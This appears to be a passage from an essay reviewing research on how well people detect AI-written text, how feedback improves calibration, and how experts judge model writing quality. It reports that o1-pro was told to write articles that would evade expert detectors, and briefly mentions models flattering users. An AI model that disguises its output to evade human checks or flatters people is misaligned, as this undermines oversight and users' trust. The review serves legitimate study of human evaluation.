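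The non-experts' belief about grammar did more harm. They expected people to write more grammatically than models, but people make more mistakes. Misreading a valid cue in this way makes a judge do worse than chance, while relying on an irrelevant one only leaves her guessing. The non-experts may have read too little model output and relied instead on a general idea of how a machine ought to sound. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises earlier research by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants followed a similar mistaken rule, assuming that personal pronouns indicated a human author.

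The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. One expert noticed that models keep reusing the same names for invented people. An Emily or a Sarah appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another asked whether the quotations sounded like real speech, and a third paid attention to how an article flowed and why anyone would have written it. The experts relied on different cues, so an article that fooled one of them usually didn't fool the others, which helps to explain why the majority vote did so well.

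The experts probably recognised more than they could put into words. Russell and colleagues paid them to list their clues and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that a reader who knew everything in it would not detect. The experts' majority vote still detected all 30. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a detector with the same guidebook, its best version detected 78% of machine-written articles across the five sets but only one of the 30 disguised ones. This fits Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. Another explanation for part of the result is that o1-pro followed its instructions imperfectly. For example, it gave people titles such as "Dr." much more often than human writers do, and the experts noticed.

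One expert wrote that a disguised article "feels slightly artificial" but could point to no clear clue. OpenAI's testers had said much the same about the GPT-4o update. In this case, however, the researchers knew that AI had written the article, so they could confirm that the expert's unease was justified.

### Learning from examples that carry a label

Russell and colleagues never told the readers which verdicts were right, so the experts must have acquired most of their skill before the study. The most likely source is their ordinary work. An editor knows that a model wrote the draft she requested from ChatGPT, and that a person wrote a column published before ChatGPT existed. Because she already knows who wrote each text, she can learn the difference without anyone checking her guesses.

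This kind of labelled exposure is a second way to meet Kahneman and Klein's requirement that people have a chance to learn the cues. Children learn to tell dogs from cats the same way, mostly by hearing adults name them. But an editor who learns from labelled examples what machine prose looks like isn't tested on it, so she doesn't find out which texts would fool her or how confident she should be.

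This explanation also suggests why only some kinds of experience help. One of the four non-experts used chatbots every day, but for tasks other than writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a figure looks for that figure, whereas an editor has to pay attention to the wording to change it. The other three worked with words, one as a writer, one in transcription and editing, and one as a tutor and copywriter, but had used models only a few times or never. Neither frequent use nor skill with language seems to have been enough by itself, although four people are too few to prove it.

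Studies of larger groups of specialists gave similar results. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes a test by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, and another in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not tell which applicants' personal statements a model had written. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, 35 medical and humanities experts judged pairs of essays correctly 70% of the time, but those with more years of teaching did no better. Such people have learned to tell good work from bad by reading thousands of student essays or applications, but few of those were texts they knew a machine had written. The closest independent support for Russell and colleagues comes from a study by Silva and colleagues, cited in *Stylometry can reveal artificial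 intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*. Experienced members of editorial boards struggled to recognise machine-written academic papers, but those who had used language models were more accurate.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), an experiment on the effects of feedback, found, however, that participants who often used language models did no better than those who seldom did. This may be because the researchers asked how often people used models but not what for, or because ordinary use teaches less than the five experts' scores suggest. Russell's study also can't rule out selection. People with a good ear for prose may be more likely to end up editing a model's drafts, and nobody tested the experts before they began. An experiment that assigns practice at random would separate the effect of practice from that of selection.

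### When a cue stops working

One of the experts, Annotator 3, caught between 86.7% and 100% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three sets, but only 16.7% of o1-pro's articles and none of the disguised ones. The other four experts caught between 86.7% and 100% in each of these last two sets.

The cause was an outdated cue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely used contractions or slang in articles, so informality had been a fairly good sign of a human author. But o1-pro used both freely, and Annotator 3 took them, along with words such as "just" and "actually", as evidence of a person. This expert never mentioned formality when explaining judgements on the second and third sets, but did so in 67% of explanations for o1-pro and 83% for the disguised articles. Annotator 3 had been perfect on Claude's articles but now did worse than the novices had on GPT-4o's, half of which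 they had caught.

Nobody told Annotator 3 that anything was wrong, and the problem was visible in the totals but not in individual verdicts. The percentages imply that Annotator 3 flagged 28, 30 and 28 articles out of 60 in the first three sets, then 5, then 1. Anyone who knew that half of each set was machine-written could have seen the failure from these counts without checking any answers. A developer could monitor its testers in the same way. If a tester who usually flags a fifth of a model's answers suddenly flags almost none, either the model has improved a great deal or the cues she relies on no longer work.

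As a group, the experts did become less confident, averaging between 4.38 and 4.48 on the first three sets but 4.21 on the o1-pro articles. On the disguised articles, they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating, 1. So confidence partly reflected how hard a set was, even though it had revealed little about who was good at the task. Some of the experts who still caught most of the disguised articles also mistook human articles for machine-written ones. Annotator 1 caught 90% of the disguised articles but wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones in that set.

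A change of developer can have the same effect as a change of generation. Annotator 2, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. This annotator relied heavily on a list of overused words, and Claude overuses different words from ChatGPT. But three other experts who hadn't used Claude caught at least 96.7%. Much of what they had learned from one company's models therefore applied to another's. It seems safest to rely on a reader who uses several kinds of cue, or on a group whose members use different ones.

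### How much weight the study can bear

Five experts and four non-experts make a very small sample, and the experts were not typical of experienced users. Russell and colleagues wanted to know how good people can get. After one of five readers in a pilot was nearly perfect, they looked for others with a similar background and found ten professional editors and writers who often used models. The ten first took a trial of five articles that most of the pilot readers had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full first set, where four of them reached the pass mark of 54 out of 60.

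So six of the ten experienced people failed the five-article trial. Some may still have been fairly good, because someone who gets 70% of such articles right would fail nearly half the time. But experience alone didn't guarantee the experts' level of skill. Annotator 3 appears to have qualified with exactly 54.

The researchers chose four of the five experts by their scores on the first set, so those scores overstate the experts' skill. The later sets are a fairer test, and the average expert still did far better than chance on them, catching about 86% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagging about 6% of human-written ones. But the non-experts never saw the later sets, so experienced and inexperienced readers can be compared directly on only 60 articles, 30 written by people and 30 by GPT-4o.

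The design may also have made the task easier than it would be outside the study. In each set, one model had written all 30 machine articles from nearly the same prompt, so readers could notice repetition. One reader joked that Dr Emily Carter "by now has more than a lifetime's worth of qualifications". Someone who saw only one of these articles would not have had that clue.

Also, half of the articles were machine-written, and flags are much less reliable when that share is lower. At the experts' average scores on the later sets, 93% of flags are correct when half of the articles are machine-written. If only one in twenty is, the figure drops to 42%, so most of the accused authors are innocent.

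All of this concerns short, professionally edited American non-fiction. In the pilot, non-experts also judged stories from a Reddit writing forum and did somewhat better, but mainly because the human authors had typed in capitals or written "u" for "you".

### Whether the advantage holds for newer models

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro all date from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the comparison with experienced readers on models from late 2025 or 2026. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviewed how well people detect AI text and cited only one study on the skill of daily users, apparently the one by Russell and colleagues. It is therefore unknown whether the experts' advantage holds for newer models, but researchers can still check whether those models leave cues that a person could learn.

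AI models leave recognisable traces in their text, at least when they write in their default style. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on text from GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. According to The Decoder, the detectors were almost flawless on AI text from simple prompts, but missed between 10% and 18% of passages when the models imitated a particular author's style. *StoryScope* (2026) trained a classifier to separate human-written from machine-written fiction using only narrative choices, leaving out features such as sentence rhythm and figurative language. It scored 93.2% on macro-F1, a standard measure of accuracy, so machine-written fiction may still be recognisable by its plot after an author removes the telltale words.

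Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had language models instead of people judge whether texts were machine-written. On more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones and wrongly flagged about one in 10,000 of the English human ones. The team includes Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer as well as an employee of Pangram, so the paper isn't an independent check on the earlier study. Still, the models explained their verdicts with cues that a person can see, such as hedged claims and stories that state their themes outright. A human reader could presumably learn many of these cues, although a model's stated reasons, like a person's, may not be its real ones.

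Some of the cues have changed since the first study. Russell's experts associated dashes with human authors because the models of the time tended to avoid them. By late 2026, Desai's detectors cited dashes with spaces around them as a mark of Claude's news articles. A reader who still treated dashes as a sign of human writing would now be repeating Annotator 3's mistake. Other cues have lasted only in some models. Gemini still gives invented people the same few default names, whereas o1-pro had already begun to use the names of real people.

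Desai and colleagues also found a pattern in models that resembles the effect of labelled exposure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for over 99% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. A plausible reason is that its training data contained many texts labelled as the older models' work and few or none from the newest. Someone who knows a company's style will recognise it in the company's next model, but has to see that model's own output to learn what is new.

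An experienced person who keeps working with current models probably still has an advantage over a novice in recognising text in a model's default style. Someone who learned the cues in 2024 and then stopped may have little of that advantage left, and may not notice. A developer may not need either person for this task, because models can now do it too. In Desai's tests, GPT-4o got only 55% of verdicts on prose right, while the best models of 2026 got about 94%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 3 cents a document, whereas Russell paid each reader $2.82 an article.

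### What recognising a style leaves out

The experts are skilled at recognising recurring style, which reveals little about whether a text is true, because a model can state a false claim in the same polished sentences as a true one. Russell and colleagues didn't examine whether the articles were accurate, and the experts mentioned factual errors in only 7% of their explanations. Ordinary readers' accuracy also differed between origin and truth in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used text from older models. When the machine-written text was truthful, participants were right about its origin 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but right about its truth 65.8% of the time. Nobody has shown that people who are excellent at recognising machine-written text are any better than others at judging whether a text is true.

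A tester learns even less about a model's safety from recognising its writing. To judge whether the model will give dangerous help or encourage someone's delusions, she has to know what it does in particular situations, which she can't learn from the adjectives it uses most. Recognition isn't a judgement of quality either, since people can prefer a text while being wrong about who wrote it.

The result bears on the unease some of OpenAI's testers felt about a change in GPT-4o's tone and style. People who read a model's answers over a long period, knowing which version wrote each one, could learn to notice such a change. Russell's experts had to tell machine prose from human prose, which is easier than telling two versions of one model apart, so the study supports the testers only indirectly. It gives a developer some reason to believe an experienced tester who reports that the style has changed,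 but not one who predicts that the change will harm users.

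## An experiment that gave some judges feedback and others none

Russell and colleagues gave their readers no feedback, so their study couldn't show whether feedback makes people better judges. Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested this in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) by randomly assigning 254 Czech speakers to receive feedback or none. Those who received feedback were more accurate, and they were no longer more likely to be wrong when they were confident.

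### Seventeen pairs of texts

The texts came from a Czech collection that includes fiction, blogs and transcribed speech. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and asked it to continue in the same manner and style. They then paired about 100 words of its continuation with about 100 words of the original author's. This produced 672 pairs, and the two passages in each pair were on roughly the same topic.

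Participants saw the two texts of a pair side by side. They decided which was easier to read and which a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each judged 17 pairs drawn at random, plus three that only checked whether they were paying attention. After every pair, one group learned which text a machine had written and whether they had answered correctly. The other group got their results only at the end. Nobody told either group what to look for.

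| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 52.0% to 58.7% | 62.4% to 67.8% |
| Change in the odds of a correct answer with each further pair | −1% (not significant) | +5% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change in the odds of a correct answer with each extra point of confidence | −13% | +9% (not significant) |

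Feedback added fewer than two correct answers out of 17 on average, but that average includes the early pairs, when judges had had little chance to learn. A gain of 5% per pair multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 between the first pair and the twentieth. Centred on the group's average, that is a rise from about 53% correct to about 75%. This is a rough estimate, since the confidence interval for the 2.7 figure runs from 1.7 to 4.5. Results also varied a good deal from pair to pair, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half.

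### A cue that participants read backwards

Participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. Anyone who always picked the harder-to-read text as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time, better than the average in either group. But participants tended to pick the easier one, because they assumed that people write more readably than machines.

Feedback weakened this belief but did not remove it. In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the participant found the human text easier to read, compared with 3.4 times as high in the feedback group.

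The researchers also measured how the human and machine texts in each pair differed in style. Participants without feedback did better when the machine's text was more static (heavier on nouns than verbs), more formal and prepared, more cohesive, or spread over more topics than the human one. They apparently expected machine text to have these traits. None of these four differences had a significant effect in the feedback group, and Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback taught people to rely less on such stereotypes.

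The evidence that feedback changed judges' beliefs is weaker for the four stylistic features than for readability. The two groups' estimates differ by about 2.4 standard errors for readability, but by less than two for each stylistic feature. The estimates for prepared versus spontaneous style are nearly the same, so feedback may not have changed that belief at all.

A few people in the group without feedback were wrong most of the time, presumably because they stuck to a bad rule. No one in the feedback group was wrong that often. Frequent use of language models didn't predict accuracy in either group. But among participants without feedback, those who believed that AI writes grammatically did better than those who doubted it, a mistake Russell's non-experts had also made.

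### Why feedback failed in earlier experiments

Earlier attempts to train people had mostly disappointing results. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had 1,000 people each judge which of 12 profiles from a site for freelancers were written by GPT-3. Half the participants learned after every profile whether they were right, but they got only 51.2% correct. In a similar experiment with dating profiles, a bonus for accuracy didn't help either.

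The profiles did contain valid cues. The researchers asked other people whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, without mentioning AI. A simple rule based on their answers identified the author 58.8% of the time. But people who were trying to spot AI also relied on misleading cues. They took long words and grammatical errors as signs of AI, although both were more common in the human profiles.

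Twelve profiles are far too few to learn such weak cues. A rule that is right 58.8% of the time fails in about five cases out of 12, and a useless one fails in about six. Showing that the first rule beats a coin toss would take about 200 labelled cases, by the standard used earlier for launches (a test at the 5% level with 80% power). A rule that is right 70% of the time, such as the readability rule in the Czech study, would need about 40. People can start to favour a rule long before they have that much evidence, but they can still learn much more from a stronger cue in a short session.

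The Czech participants also had the advantage of seeing both texts together, so each answer let them compare the two directly. Jakesch and colleagues had trained their model further on tens of thousands of real profiles, which probably made its imitations harder to spot.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested three short trainings for telling GPT-3's writing from people's. Each person judged five texts. Accuracy was 50% without training, 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after three practice pairs and 55% after three single practice examples. Both kinds of practice included answers and explanations. Only the improvement to 55% was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Three examples may be too few, since the Czech feedback group needed about half a session to do clearly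 better than the group without feedback.

People may also need a reason to use the feedback. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students read passages one sentence at a time and say where a machine had taken over from the human author. They all saw the correct answer after each round. Students who got a fixed amount of course credit did not improve with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). Students in another class, who earned credit based on their scores and also got a guide to common machine errors, did improve (0.42).

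We can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the credit, because the same class got both. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a student's score, but keener students may have been more likely to read it. Milička's participants improved without a guide or a reward for accuracy, so neither seems necessary when the cues are strong enough.

### Learning when one cannot tell

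The Czech participants without feedback were wrong most often when they felt most certain. When they rated their confidence 7 out of 7, they got fewer than half of the pairs right. Participants with feedback did much better at that level.

Confident answers tended to be more accurate in the feedback group, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The relation between confidence and accuracy differed between the groups by about 3.2 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. It is therefore fairly certain that feedback stopped confidence from being a sign of error, but less certain that it made confidence a good guide to accuracy.

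Feedback changed which answers people felt confident about, but average confidence was almost the same in both groups. The experiment measured only part of calibration, because a 6 on its seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. To measure testers' calibration properly, a developer would have to ask them for percentages.

A tester can get better at recognizing when she can't tell, even if her verdicts become no more accurate. Suppose she judges 100 answers, each either faulty or sound. Twenty contain a strong cue, and she gets 90% of those right. She guesses on the other 80, so she is right about 58 times overall. If she feels equally sure of all 100 verdicts, a developer can't rely on any of them much more than on a coin toss. If she has learned which 20 she can judge, her score is still 58, but the developer can act on those 20 verdicts and check the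 rest some other way.

She does need a way to tell which cases are easy. Where every cue is weak, she can't pick out a reliable 20, and a little feedback won't make her much more accurate. But enough feedback can at least show her that she is doing little better than guessing. That is worth knowing before delaying a launch or, in Milička and colleagues' example, accusing a student of cheating.

Training can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. After Clark's practice examples, people marked about 65% of their answers "definitely" human or machine, up from about 50%, but their accuracy rose by only five points. A developer that trains its testers should therefore measure confidence as well as accuracy, because training may make testers more persuasive but hardly more reliable.

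### From students to professional testers

Milička's participants were lay judges with an average age of 24, most of them from a university laboratory's volunteer pool. Testers have seen far more model output and may start with better cues, but they may also hold their beliefs more firmly. Milička and colleagues cite a study of student essays in which experienced teachers were as prone to overconfidence as novices.

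The closest evidence about training professionals comes from research on images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts half an hour of training in telling real images from AI-generated ones. The analysts improved by 9 percentage points, according to a published summary. Training also seems to help people with unusual talent. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces improved about as much as ordinary participants after hints about flaws in the images and feedback on each practice trial.

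Other results with faces are less encouraging. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) write that teaching people to look for particular visual flaws has proved largely ineffective, and they propose training people's overall impressions of a face instead. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short training raised accuracy by 3.69 points. People caught more fakes but also mistook more real faces for fakes, apparently because they had become more suspicious in general. Kamali's analysts, by contrast, improved mostly by wrongly rejecting fewer real images.

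The Czech experiment can't show which of these would happen to a tester. Every pair contained exactly one machine-written text, so suspecting every text didn't help. But a tester usually sees one answer at a time and has to decide whether it has any fault.

A tester also sees faults much less often than the participants saw machine-written texts. Each participant saw 17 of them in one sitting, one in each pair. If 2% of a model's answers are flattering, she has to read about 850 answers to see 17 flattering ones, unless someone mixes known cases into her work. Feedback on launches comes even more slowly.

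The Czech study also didn't test whether the learning lasts. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) hints that it can. Middle-school pupils who tried to spot an AI player in a group game improved from round to round and did better from the start on a second day. However, the analysis covers only 215 votes, and the pupils faced the same AI on both days. The skill may not carry over to a new model, as Annotator 3 found with o1-pro. The pupils also learned to ask questions that exposed the AI's limitations, such as questions about its physical surroundings. Testers can do this too, whereas Milička's participants could only read what they were shown.

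The hardest condition to reproduce is certainty about the correct answer. The researchers knew who had written every text, but often nobody knows whether an answer is too flattering or a piece of advice is tactful. Colleagues' opinions are an unreliable substitute because colleagues can share the same mistakes. Jakesch's participants were right about as often as chance, but they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance because many of them shared the same wrong ideas about machine writing. If the researchers had told them what the majority thought instead of who had written each profile, the feedback would have reinforced those ideas.

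## Judging the quality of a model's writing

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Its testers liked how the model wrote, but in a small public poll most voters preferred the older GPT-4. Researchers can look up who wrote a text, but there is no such answer to look up when two people disagree about which of two poems is better, so it isn't obvious what skill at judging writing consists of.

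### Five prompts and a claim of finer taste

In its system card for GPT-4.5, which covers the model's testing and safety, OpenAI (2025) wrote that internal testers found the model warm, intuitive and natural. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of the queries in three sets.

Shortly after GPT-4.5's release, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, held a blind vote on X between GPT-4's and GPT-4.5's answers to five prompts. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* quotes his announcement, in which he promised to reveal after eight hours which model had written which answer. According to *GPT-4.5* (2025), an Investing.com article, GPT-4.5 won only the first prompt, a humorous exchange of insults between the two models, with 56% of the votes. It got 43% for a stand-up routine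 about OpenAI, and 35% or 36% for each of the other three, which were an invented literary genre, a poem by a retired search engine and the to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome.

Karpathy was surprised, because he thought GPT-4.5 was better in subtle ways such as tone and cadence. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), he preferred it on all five prompts and attributed the gap to "high taste", his ability to perceive nuances that casual users missed. Sam Altman had used a similar phrase ten days before the launch, when he wrote that GPT-4.5 was strongly impressing "high-taste testers", according to the technology site BGR.

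### Other explanations for the vote

Karpathy may be right. Russell's experts noticed features of machine prose that novices overlooked or misread, and people who read a lot of model output could similarly notice rhythm or wit that others miss. But the claim can easily become circular. If preferring GPT-4.5 is what shows high taste, no vote could count against the claim. In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees this risk, although he believes "taste" refers to something real.

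Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in his newsletter, sided with the public on four of the five prompts and preferred GPT-4.5 on only two. On the other three he thought both answers were bad. Long experience with models therefore doesn't reliably lead people to Karpathy's view.

Five prompts is also a very small sample. If the two models were equally good and each prompt were a coin toss, GPT-4.5 would win one or none of the five about 19% of the time. Even if users preferred it on 57% of all prompts, roughly the lowest share in OpenAI's tests, it would do that badly about 11% of the time. More votes on the same five prompts would only have shown more precisely which of those ten answers people liked.

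The voters were people who happened to see Karpathy's post, not a random sample of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's testers may not have been representative either, and they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o rather than GPT-4, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

Karpathy's own preference was not blind, because he had set up the comparison and knew which answers came from the newer model. In a later comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he feared that vibe checks mislead people because the samples are small and leave too much room for confirmation bias. Another commenter suggested that heavy users notice behaviour they haven't seen in other models and are impressed by its novelty. On that view, experienced testers do notice more, but they may be noticing novelty rather than quality.

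A larger experiment could separate these explanations. It would need several hundred prompts and several answers from each model. Neither the users nor the experienced testers judging the answers should know which model wrote them. If a random sample of users preferred GPT-4.5, the poll had probably used unusual prompts or reached unusual voters. If users still preferred GPT-4 but experienced testers consistently agreed on GPT-4.5, the testers would be responding to something in the text. If the testers agreed with one another no more than the users did, Karpathy's choice would look like a personal preference.

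Testers should also see some pairs twice, since a person whose choice changes from one week to the next is probably not perceiving a fine difference. Finally, someone could point out the supposed nuances to the users and ask them to vote again. Users who change their votes might have missed the nuances the first time, while the rest may want something else from a poem.

### Trained writers and general readers

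In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a controlled experiment with blinded judges, though it compared models with human writers rather than with each other. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online in the United States and Britain.

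The experts wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote excerpts from the same prompt. Readers then saw a human excerpt beside a model's and chose the better-written one. In a separate task they saw the original author's passage with the two excerpts and chose the excerpt that captured the style better. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each of the 150 pairs, and no expert judged their own work.

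The researchers then took 30 of the living authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works. Three experts and 21 general readers judged each of 90 new pairs.

| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt (odds ratio in brackets) | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
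| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

The paper states the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models are derived from its odds ratios. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds that a reader chose the AI excerpt by the odds that she chose the human one. With only two options, those odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI excerpt. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI excerpt in a little more than one in four comparisons, although it could be mistaken for an eightfold preference for human writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the 28 writers, reports a stronger preference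 for human writing, which was chosen over prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases.

The two groups clearly differed over the prompted models. Experts preferred the human writing, while general readers preferred the models' writing and saw no difference in style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing, general readers by a wider margin. The experts' preference on quality was modest (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%) and rests on only 30 AI excerpts, each paired with three human ones.

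Experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the prompted excerpts, it was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. After fine-tuning, it rose to 0.67 among experts and 0.12 among general readers. The experts therefore shared a standard. They applied it without knowing who had written each excerpt, since otherwise they would probably not have preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to that of their own colleagues.

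Experts can share a standard that is wrong. These experts came from similar programmes and were aged 25 to 35, according to the companion paper, so they may have learned the same fashions, much as Jakesch's participants shared the same wrong ideas about machine writing. Researchers could expose the participants' mistake by checking who wrote each text, but they can't expose a shared mistake about literary quality that way.

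### What fine-tuning removed

Prompted models tend to write in clichés, and fine-tuning models on an author's books removed many of these recognisable habits. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were much less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like. General readers' choices tracked these ratings much less closely.

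Experts may have disliked the clichés as bad writing, or they may have marked the writing down because they recognised a machine's style. The first explanation probably accounts for part of the result, since the density of clichés explained 16.4% of the relation between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, and three measured features of style together explained 25.4%. Much of the relation remains unexplained, so the second is still possible. Asking readers to guess the author of each excerpt after choosing would help to separate the two.

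Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers, who had by then learned that excerpts they preferred were by AI. Many lost confidence in their taste and wondered whether they could still call themselves experts. But knowing who wrote a text doesn't show whether it is good, and the writers had made a mistake only if human writing is always better. Scoring the GPT-4.5 poll has the same problem. Mowshowitz counted three of his five votes as wrong, on the assumption that the newer model's answers were better.

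### What a verdict on quality could predict

Experts and general readers can disagree without either group judging badly, because they look for different things. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, general readers mostly praised writing that flowed, was easy to follow, or moved them. Experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled readers' preferences as weighted combinations of textual features and found a similar division. One group, made up mostly of experts, gave more weight to how a story develops its themes and emotions. This helps explain why earlier studies conflicted. According to the paper, average readers in those studies preferred AI writing even to the work of top writers, while literary experts preferred the work of professional writers to AI writing.

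A tester who calls a model's writing good could mean that trained readers would admire it, that users will prefer it, or that users will be better off with it. Each claim can be wrong, but the evidence against each is different.

| What the tester claims | What would show whether she was right | When she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers will judge it better written | Blind choices by a panel of such readers | Within days |
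| Users will prefer it | Blind choices by a representative sample of users | Within days |
| Users will be better off with it | A comparison of people assigned at random to different models | After months |

Agreement with trained readers is the easiest measure of quality to turn into a test. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had screenwriters choose the better story in 500 pairs and explain their choices, then scored automated judges by how often they agreed with the screenwriters. A human tester could take the same test and get feedback after every pair. She would learn the screenwriters' standard, including any prejudices they share, and disagreements among them would limit how high she could score.

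Karpathy's poll was useful feedback for a tester who wants to predict users' preferences. He expected people to prefer GPT-4.5, but on four of the five prompts most voters didn't. Even if his taste was good, he predicted these voters' choices poorly. A tester who wrote down the percentage she expected before each such poll could find out how far off she was.

Good taste may even be a handicap if a tester assumes that users share it. Suppose an expert in Chakrabarty's study had predicted that each general reader would choose as she did. She would have been right about 47% of the time on the quality of the prompted excerpts, if the two groups' choices on a particular pair were otherwise unrelated. Someone who always guessed that the reader would choose the AI excerpt would have been right about 57% of the time. An expert who knew how other people's tastes differ from hers could do better, as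 a good commercial editor presumably does, but that skill is separate from having good taste, which makes this another case of fractionated expertise.

General readers agreed so little with one another that a tester can't expect to predict an individual's choice well. A tester can more realistically predict the share of users who will prefer a model. That share can be close to half. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

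A blind comparison is a better test of whether users like AI writing than asking their opinion of it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for their clarity and how exciting they were. Yet the participants who discussed the task afterwards expressed mostly negative views of such writing. Testers may be similarly mistaken about their own standards, so a developer would do better to score their choices than their stated principles.

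### Benefit over months

None of these preference studies measured which model left people better off after months of use. Chakrabarty's readers judged short excerpts, and the voters in Karpathy's poll saw one answer from each model to each prompt. Initial approval can be a poor guide to benefit, as the A/B test of the GPT-4o update showed. A friendly tone could win a blind comparison whether or not it helps anyone. OpenAI's testers liked GPT-4.5's warmth, but one user quoted by Mowshowitz complained that the model lavished praise on people.

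To measure benefit, a developer would have to define it for a particular use. For a writing assistant, it might mean that people write better without help after three months, or that they still like the drafts they accepted. The developer would then randomly assign people to different models and follow them over time. It might replace the models before the results arrived, so a tester would get few chances to learn from the results.

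The same kind of study could test the claim that experienced testers have finer taste. They have read thousands of answers, so a phrase that charms a new user may be stale to them. If so, they notice now what ordinary users will notice after months of use. To test this, Karpathy's voters could have used both models for three months and then voted on new pairs. If their votes had moved towards GPT-4.5, the testers' preference would have predicted what users come to want, whether or not one accepts the testers' taste. Otherwise, their preference would be no guide to what users come to want.

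### Knowing writing and knowing models

Chakrabarty chose experts for their knowledge of writing, whereas Karpathy's authority came from his knowledge of models. A trained writer may recognise a weak metaphor without knowing that the model produces the same one every day. Practised users may recognise such habits even if they can't tell whether a poem scans. Russell's experts had both kinds of knowledge, but they had to identify authors, not judge quality.

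Knowledge of models can also distort a tester's judgment of quality. She might overrate a new model because its style is unfamiliar, or underrate a good passage because it contains a phrase she associates with machines. To measure both effects, a developer could have writers and non-writers judge the same unlabelled answers. Half of each group would have long experience with models. If the writers agreed with one another regardless of how often they used models, they would be relying on their knowledge of writing. If experienced users preferred new models only until those models became familiar, novelty would be the likely reason.

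Most testers also have to compare models, and people who agree that a model writes better than a human may still disagree about which model writes best. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) had three readers score Korean essays by students and by four models. All three gave every model a higher average than the students. But two ranked Qwen2 first and the third ranked GPT-4o first, and they also disagreed about whether Solar or Llama 3.1 was better. A single verdict on quality would also have hidden the fact that the students did best on creative content, where they received 8 of 18 possible positive ratings, compared with 5 for the best model.

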